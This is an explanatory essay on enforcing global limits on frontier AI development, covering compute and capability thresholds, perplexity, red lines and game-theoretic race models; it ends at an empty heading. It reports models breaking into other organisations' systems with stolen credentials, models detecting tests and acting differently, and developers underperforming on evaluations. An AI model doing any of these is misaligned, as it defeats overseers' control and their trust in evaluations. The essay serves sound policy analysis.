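# Can a global limit on dangerous AI development be enforced without coordination?

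## What a shared limit is and who would have to keep it

On 30 November 2026, two leading AI companies asked for limits on their own work. OpenAI proposed an industry-wide ceiling on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law to slow the most advanced development. No existing body could impose either proposal on every company and country able to build such systems.

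A shared limit is a point in AI development that no relevant actor should pass, either at all or until stated safeguards exist. A company can limit itself, and a government can limit the companies on its territory. A global limit normally needs coordination, in which actors make their choices depend on one another's through agreement, communication or a common rule. There is little coordination on AI so far. The question is how much of a limit could hold if some actors stay outside it or if there is no agreement at all.

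### The danger in question

OpenAI's proposal centres on loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a dated list of incidents from later that year. OpenAI's systems used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had got into other organisations' systems. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath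 Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, blames such escapes on badly designed test environments. On his reading, the incidents show what a model can do when a barrier fails, but they are weaker evidence about whether people could lose control permanently.

Mass-casualty misuse, in which somebody uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, is a separate worry. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the practical difficulty of obtaining and making these weapons still protects the public.

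Another concern is AI that does AI research. If each advance speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years. Safety work would fall behind, and there would be less time to notice that a developer had exceeded the limit.

Nobody has a settled estimate of how large these dangers are. Evidence on the gravest of them comes from theory, modelling and laboratory studies, since the events have not happened. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from a standstill in AI progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work, and treat all four as plausible. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he counts delayed medical and scientific benefits as a drawback of stopping. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies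 that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. This disagreement affects enforcement because a government that thinks the danger is small has less reason to keep to a limit or to take on the burden of punishing others who break it.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company or state project that can train AI models near the most capable that exist. A limit could apply at almost any step of its work.

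Training an AI model requires specialised chips that carry out many calculations at once, and developers install them by the thousand in data centres. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, and the largest training runs of 2030 may each need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, enough for millions of homes. These inputs are large and slow to produce, so a government can act before a model exists by restricting the sale or export of chips, or the power supply.

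The developer then collects and cleans data and begins pre-training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each error an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the resources to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The computation that produces a model is called a training run.

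FLOP measures the size of a run. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total number of them gives the size. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip gets through 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The total is

10<sup>5</sup> × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

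Half as many chips running for twice as long would perform the same total FLOP. A compute threshold is a limit on that total, such as a rule that nobody may exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without a licence. A capability threshold is instead based on what a model can do, or how it scores on a test. A developer can calculate the FLOP before training starts, but can only estimate what the model will be able to do until training is under way.

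After pre-training, the developer refines the model on selected examples or rewards it for correct answers. This step, called post-training, needs less computation and more labour. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A limit on pre-training alone would therefore miss a growing share of the progress.

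The company usually uses the finished model internally first, where outsiders see little of it. Staff can use it to write code for its successor, so it may speed up work on the next model before any customer has used it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a training run, an internal use or a release.

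A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, which it can later withdraw, or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A limit on open-weight models is therefore useful only if it applies before they are published.

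Capabilities can also spread through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have transferred advanced skills this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation works even when the stronger model's parameters are secret, but it does not advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy. A lawful release in one country can therefore help a developer elsewhere who never accepted the limit build more capable models.

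### Whose conduct matters

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent and ByteDance. Companies and institutes in France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland also build general-purpose language models, though a limit set at the level of the most capable models might not affect them for some time.

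The US and Chinese governments are the obvious enforcers because they have legal power over nearly all the leading developers. But they might also break the limit themselves. Reddy points out in a column for The Indian Express that both would presumably value AI that finds software vulnerabilities, since it would strengthen their own cyber operations.

Chip makers matter because they can influence who trains at scale by choosing whom to sell to. Nvidia designs many of the processors, Google designs its own, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the advanced ones. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and it did not need China's consent. Publishers of open-weight models, including several of the Chinese developers, matter because they cannot control a model once they have published it. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed with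 industry whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models.

An actor can undermine a limit by defecting or by holding out. A defector crosses the limit while others keep to it, or after promising to keep to it. A holdout never accepted the limit and continues the development it forbids. Other parties can accuse a defector of breaking its word, but they need some other basis for pressuring a holdout, which made no promise.

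The damage a single holdout does depends on whether safety from AI is a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone benefits from it but the actor that contributes least sets its level. A sea dyke is the standard example, because its lowest stretch determines whether everyone's land floods. Amodei reasons this way when he argues, according to Diario TI, that one company's failure to comply could endanger the public. Yet he also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If that is right, careful developers can partly make up for careless ones, and safety from AI is not strictly a weakest-link good.

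### Between companies and between states

Reddy describes the AI race as a collective action problem among both companies and countries. Everyone might gain if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. A company that delays a product or withholds a powerful capability gives competitors a chance to take its users, developers and investors. The same reasoning applies to countries that see AI as an instrument of national power. The American government has resisted calls to slow down and controls chip exports to keep its lead over China.

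A government could bind all the companies in its country with one law, but nobody has the same power over governments. Companies and governments also give each other reasons to delay. A government that fears a foreign rival will hesitate to restrain its own companies, and each company then has no assurance that the others will keep the limit.

People who discuss a limit on AI development do not always make clear whether they mean a national or a global one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction, which may be the United States alone or the world. An American law could fully achieve this within the United States without limiting development in other countries.

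### Recognising, agreeing, complying, enforcing

Arguments about AI limits often fail to distinguish between recognising a danger, agreeing on a limit, complying with it and enforcing it. On a street outside a school, every driver may recognise that cars pass too fast and that a child could die. They may still disagree about whether the limit should be 20 or 30 kilometres an hour, or whether it should apply at night. If the town agrees on 30, a driver who is late for work may still do 50. If there is no camera and no fine, the limit is not enforced and he faces no penalty.

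Recognition of the danger from AI has grown considerably. Lifland and colleagues describe an open letter from the summer of 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. But those who see a danger have not agreed on what to do, and they could not all sign the same text. OpenAI wants a ceiling that moves as safeguards improve, while Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and prefers to slow down. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. No one can yet comply with a shared limit in the strict sense, either. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but it was following its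 own decision.

People do not always need to be forced to comply with a rule. Drivers keep to one side of the road with hardly any policing, because a driver who switched sides alone would crash. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep even with no higher authority to compel it. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether a limit would work this way. If crossing the limit would probably ruin whoever crossed it, and every developer believed this, developers would mostly keep to it without enforcement. If crossing it brings a commercial or military lead and only an uncertain chance of disaster, the limit is much more like a speed limit, which drivers often break unless it is policed.

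### What a limit needs in order to hold

A limit that some actor would rather cross needs a line that all sides can recognise, a way to detect a breach, and a consequence that makes a breach not worth it. Verification means that others check whether an actor is keeping to the limit. Enforcement means making a breach either impossible or not worthwhile.

Simple arithmetic connects these requirements. Let *G* be what an actor gains by crossing, *p* the chance that others detect and establish the breach, and *C* the cost they then impose. Crossing does not pay, on average, when

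*p* × *C* > *G*.

If the chance of detection, *p*, is one in four, the penalty, *C*, has to exceed four times the gain to deter a breach. A vaguely defined limit lowers *p* even where inspection is good, because the accused can always argue that no breach took place. If the other parties lack the will or the means to punish, *C* is close to zero and better detection won't deter anyone.

The inequality leaves out timing, which may be the harder problem for AI. A fine works for speeding because the town can still collect it afterward. It would not work against a developer whose new system had already escaped control or had made its owner too powerful to punish. Inspectors would have to find the breach, and someone would have to act on it, within the weeks or months of a training run. Withholding chips avoids some of this difficulty because it prevents the run instead of relying on a later penalty.

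OpenAI's proposal falls well short of these requirements. It suggests a measure of capability but gives no number, and it names neither an inspector nor a penalty. The company also says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards.

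## How the limit would be defined and measured

A limit on AI development can take four forms. It can forbid certain behaviours or uses of AI, cap the computation in a training run, stop development at a level of capability, or require a safeguard before a developer goes further. The form determines what inspectors have to measure and whether they can measure it before the dangerous model exists.

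| Form of limit | What an inspector measures | Who supplies the measurement | Earliest useful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden behaviour or use | What a system does, or what people do with it | The developer's tests, then regulators and courts | After training, for most behaviours |
| Compute threshold | FLOP in the training run | The developer, from its plans and records | Before training |
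| Capability threshold | Scores on tests | The developer, a government agency or a licensed evaluator | During training |
| Required safeguard | Whether a protection works well enough | An evaluator who reviews the developer's evidence | Before whichever step the rule blocks |

### Forbidden behaviours and uses

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of expert meetings, proposed five "red lines". Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

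- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

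The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross these lines.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which two non-profit groups launched at the United Nations that September, urged governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed under its brand name, Z.ai. The organisers give examples of forbidden uses, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and of forbidden behaviours, such as self-replication. They endorse no specific line and leave the definitions, which are the hardest part of the work, to scientists and diplomats. That probably made the call easier to sign.

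This kind of limit is weakest where it relies on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses power-seeking as its example. A system that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task has increased its power, and it is hard to say when that becomes undue. Self-replication is easier to define because copying is an identifiable event. But if AI agents design a successor and an engineer approves it with one click, people could argue over whether that click counts as the "assistance" that the IDAIS wording requires. Similarly, whether OpenAI's systems crossed the cyberattack line in the Hugging Face break-in depends on what counts as a serious loss.

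Even a precise prohibition would be hard to apply, because developers would have to prove that their systems will never do what it forbids. The OECD article concludes that the developers of current language models probably cannot. They don't understand well enough how the models work, and people deliberately search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, so a low failure rate in ordinary tests proves little. Regulators who took this burden of proof literally would have to stop today's frontier models, while accepting weaker evidence would require them to decide how much is enough.

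### Compute, capability and safeguards

A compute threshold avoids most arguments over wording, since 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is clearly over a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. But FLOP measure the computation used to build a model, not how capable it is. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability, and they get more of their progress from post-training. A fixed cap therefore permits stronger models over time. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but would then have to supervise more and more developers.

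Partly for these reasons, many people would rather limit capability directly. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would have a qualified agency set the thresholds and does not suggest values for them.

Capability thresholds depend on tests, which go out of date quickly. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) observed that it had become hard to create a durable benchmark. AI systems had matched people much sooner than expected on several new benchmarks, including one of science questions that take experts hours to answer with Google's help. Once every leading model scores near the maximum on a test, it can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

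A rule against *training* a model with a given capability also has to rely on a forecast made before the model can be tested. Once it can be, its score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, and a developer close to the limit has a reason not to try very hard. Some models also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently than in ordinary use.

These weaknesses matter less if a regulator uses the two thresholds together. The IDAIS scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. A compute threshold for registration only has to catch every run that deserves a closer look, not mark the point where models become dangerous, because testers can then examine what each model can do.

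A required safeguard allows AI development to proceed only if specified protections are in place. The OECD article compares this to nuclear regulation, under which an operator must show that a plant has an extremely low chance of failure before starting it, even if the operator does not yet know how to build one that safe. The regulator does not have to predict which AI capability will cause harm. However, engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail, and nobody has a comparable method for assessing how AI might fail. Evaluators would have to judge the developer's argument, and competent evaluators could disagree.

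### OpenAI's proposal

The proposal OpenAI published on 30 November, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, combines a capability threshold with a required safeguard. They want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, arguing that a system vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that its goals are those its makers intend. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

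Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The criteria for going beyond the first limit would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki would hold developers at the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

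Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post names no first limit, inspector or penalty. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman also accept that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

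### How perplexity works

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training and records the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) ].

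If a model gives every correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. A model that alternates between probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 also scores 4, because perplexity depends on the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 1/4 in both cases. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

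Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported the company's own figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models, and the typical probability they gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

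Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that perplexity stays informative when other tests do not. The benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were of little use by the time of GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Speaking in a personal capacity, the employee said that perplexity is a better basis for a limit than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

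Pachocki also lists difficulties with his measure. One is comparing laboratories, which train and test on different data. Microsoft was able to score its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, at 0.819, because OpenAI gave it permission to use the set and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. For other developers, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes, so that the choice of tokens doesn't matter. They would still need a common test set.

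A more serious objection is that perplexity doesn't measure gains from reasoning. A model that works through a problem step by step can do far more than one that answers at once, yet its perplexity is the same. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's published scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. If governments in 2023 had forbidden any model with a score much better than GPT-4's, they would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

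The scale is also uneven. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, and nobody knows how low a model can score. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the minimum. Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers make the related objection that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

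Another difficulty is that developers have so far tried to lower their perplexity scores, but a developer near a legal limit would want its score to stay high. OpenAI's published figures come from tests on its internal code. A developer could train a generally powerful model on little code of that type, and the model would look weaker on this test than it really was. Perplexity may therefore be a good way to track progress but become less reliable once a company can lose a training run because of its score.

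### Why an uncertain line weakens restraint

Even developers who want to avoid disaster may not restrain themselves if they don't know where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They did not tell the students that the experiment was about climate change.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and give them to the group. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, regardless of who bought it. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

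When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. The other two failed because one player in each gave much less than he had pledged. In another version, the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups reached the threshold, so uncertainty about the *size* of the disaster did not stop them.

Groups did far worse when they did not know where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg let a computerised wheel pick it after the players had bought their chips, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. None of the 20 groups that faced this uncertainty avoided the loss. Ten of them also did not know how large the loss would be. In the other ten, players pledged an average of about 16 chips each but gave fewer than eight.

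The incentives explain the change. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players have each given 15 chips. The tenth can avoid a €15 loss by spending €6 on 15 chips of his own. But if the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. He also receives 5 cents for every chip given, so he gets back 20 cents on a chip that costs him €1, while the ten players together get €2. The group would gain if everybody paid, but each member does better by letting the others pay.

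The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty is too much. If the range of possible thresholds is *R* chips wide, another expensive chip is worth buying when

15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which requires *R* to be no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a study they published in *Nature Climate Change*, tested the prediction with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

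| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range only ten chips wider, no group avoided it. The results in the top and bottom rows exactly match the 2012 results, so the two papers probably share those sessions, and the later one is not an independent replication.

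### How far the experiments apply to AI

The point at which AI becomes dangerous is at least as uncertain. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer that stops at 0.72 accepts all the disadvantages of stopping and cannot tell whether it has prevented anything. In the experiments, when the threshold was uncertain, participants most often bought exactly the ten cheap chips. Developers may likewise take the inexpensive precautions and avoid the ones that would make them lose their position.

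Agreeing on a clear number is also not enough. Players facing the uncertain threshold proposed targets averaging about 166 chips, higher than in the groups that knew the threshold, and then gave about half of that. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) warns against confusing a policy benchmark with a property of the climate system. A minimum perplexity would be a policy benchmark. Everyone could use it to identify a breach, but the danger might begin well before or well after that point.

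In other respects the game is a poor model of AI development. The students were equals who played for small sums, made one simultaneous choice and could not punish each other. A handful of frontier developers can watch one another for years and respond to what they see, which should make cooperation easier. But a developer that crosses a limit may gain a commercial or military lead, whereas a student who held back his chips saved a few euros. The students' contributions also added up, so a generous player could make up for a mean one, but restraint by other developers cannot compensate if one reckless developer can endanger everybody.

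The result about the size of the disaster applies least well to AI. Every student knew that missing the threshold would cost him at least €10, but some AI developers and governments doubt that there is a catastrophe to avoid.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later experimental study, reports in its introduction that groups in the earlier experiments cooperated less when the threshold was uncertain than when it was known, but more than when there was no threshold. Warnings about dangerous AI capabilities may therefore produce some restraint even if nobody can say where those capabilities begin, though perhaps not enough.

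### Leaving the judgement to a trusted body

Many laws work without an exact line. A ban on careless driving doesn't specify a speed, and a court decides whether a particular driver was careless. The OECD article proposes something similar for AI. Policymakers, regulators and experts would describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. A developer unsure about a training run could ask for a ruling before it starts, which would settle the matter for that run even if the general rule remained vague. Whoever issues the rulings could also respond to a new training method that the drafters of a numerical limit had not foreseen.

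Within one country, this is a good answer to much of the problem, because Amodei's qualified agency could have access to a company's models and the legal power to stop it. Between rival countries it is harder. The American and Chinese governments, for example, would each give little weight to the other's agency when it judged whether safeguards were "sufficient". The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest an impartial international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments would have to coordinate to create it, and it would have to rule within the weeks or months that a training run lasts.

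An interpreter can settle what the rule means but not where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of an uncertain threshold does not deter people, a deliberate penalty has to. They give the example of trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The parties can decide exactly where such a penalty starts, even if they will never know where the catastrophe would.

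## Why actors who accept the limit may still cross it

An actor can agree that a limit is in the right place and still expect to do better by crossing it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help identify when this happens. Much depends on how dangerous each actor thinks crossing would be and what it expects its rivals to do.

### Two rivals at the limit

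The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two rival companies or countries each decide, at the same time, whether to hold at the limit or cross it, and neither can punish the other later. If both hold, each scores 0. If either crosses, a catastrophe follows with probability *p*, in which case each side loses *L* = 90. If there is no catastrophe, a side that crosses alone gains *G* = 10, and the side that held loses *D* = 10 by falling behind. If both cross and there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to come out ahead, so the gain and the loss cancel out on average.

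If the rival holds, crossing yields on average

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* = 10 − 100*p*.

This exceeds the 0 from holding only if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), which here is 10/100, or 10 per cent. The table gives one side's average score at a risk below that threshold and at one above it.

| | Risk of catastrophe 5% | Risk of catastrophe 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
| It crosses, the rival holds | +5 | −10 |
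| It holds, the rival crosses | −14 | −26 |
| Both cross | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5 per cent, each side scores higher by crossing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cross and score −4.5, although each would have scored 0 if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold would not help, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it.

At 20 per cent, crossing alone loses 10 points, so each side holds if it expects the other to. But if the rival crosses, holding yields −26 and crossing −18, because the danger is there either way and a side that crosses at least has a chance of coming out ahead. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides hold, and in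 the other, both cross.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the discussion site LessWrong, uses almost the same model. In its version, the threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 50 per cent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent.

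### How much confidence holding requires

Above the threshold, each side has to judge whether its rival will hold. Let *q* be the chance that it will. At a risk of 20 per cent, holding is the better choice when

*q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × (−26) > *q* × (−10) + (1 − *q*) × (−18),

which simplifies to 18*q* > 8. Each side must therefore give the other more than a 44 per cent chance of holding. It also matters what each thinks the other believes. If Washington suspects that Beijing sees only a 30 per cent chance of American restraint, it should expect Beijing to cross and should then cross too, even though both governments would rather hold.

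Wagman (2026) makes the same argument without algebra in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She does not expect the two governments to trust each other, and wants verification to provide that confidence instead.

The loss from falling behind, *D*, does not affect the 10 per cent threshold, so the LessWrong post is correct that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear still makes holding harder. If *D* is 30 instead of 10, a side that holds while the other crosses scores −42, whereas it would score −26 if it crossed too. To justify holding, a side's confidence that the other will hold must then be 62 per cent, up from 44.

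For the limit to hold, both sides must also think the danger is high. Suppose one puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5. The optimist will cross whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist expects this and faces a payoff of −26 from holding back or −18 from crossing, so it crosses too. With more actors, it is more likely that at least one is this optimistic, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

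### Whether a second crosser adds to the danger

The example has so far assumed that the risk is the same whether one side crosses or both do. If the risk is higher when both cross, each side has less reason to follow the other across. Let *r* be the risk when both cross. If one side crosses, the other gets −90*r* by crossing too and −26 by holding, so holding is better once *r* exceeds 26/90, or about 29 per cent. Above that level, each side would hold even if it were certain that the other would cross.

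That point would be easy to reach. If each side had an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the joint risk would be 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 36 per cent. With independent risks, trust matters only if each side's risk is between 10 and about 11 per cent. Both sides cross the limit if the risk is below that range and keep to it if the risk is above.

Whether the risks are independent depends on how AI would develop. The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, can defeat or prevent every later one. In that case only the winner's precautions matter, and a second actor that crosses the limit adds danger mainly by making the first hurry. The post's author accepted in the comments that if the loser's system could also cause catastrophe, there would be a range of risks at which both sides would respect the limit without any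 assurance that the other would. The two risks would also overlap if rivals used similar training methods that shared a flaw.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that rivals race despite the shared catastrophe, because it cancels out of the conditions that determine when they move. In the example, if the rival is certain to cross and a second crosser adds no risk, a side's expected loss from catastrophe is 18 points whether it holds or crosses, so only the fear of falling behind affects its choice. If the rival is holding, the loss does not cancel out, because crossing creates a danger that did not exist before. The paper's conclusion is therefore most convincing for an actor that already regards its rival's crossing as inevitable.

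### The "Racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, used to estimate how much safety rival teams would sacrifice to be first. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, published the paper.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

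If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. At *e* = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When *µ* is high, a team can rarely overtake a more skilled one by dropping its precautions.

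Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival that would otherwise have succeeded is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

*s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

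With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, since they have little hope of winning otherwise. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of *Δ* over the second team, its safety level is *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at *µ* = 2:

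| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases more teams do too. An exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a large field is then probably a strong team, which has less reason to take risks.

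Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A leader that learns it has a close rival takes fewer precautions than it would have taken without knowing. But making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, it lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 per cent.

Enmity in the model measures how bad losing is on a scale that runs from disaster to victory, so an actor that greatly fears disaster has a low enmity even if it detests its rival. The two sides in the earlier example have an enmity of only 0.2. With two teams, public capabilities and *µ* = 2, this lowers the chance of disaster from 42 per cent to about 10 per cent. Rivals that accept the danger take much more care, though they still take some risk to win.

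In the model, however, some team always builds the AI, so it can be used to study how carefully rivals would race, but not whether they would stop at a limit. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon also object that the model leaves out the players' motives for investing in the race.

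### When the gain exceeds the shared risk

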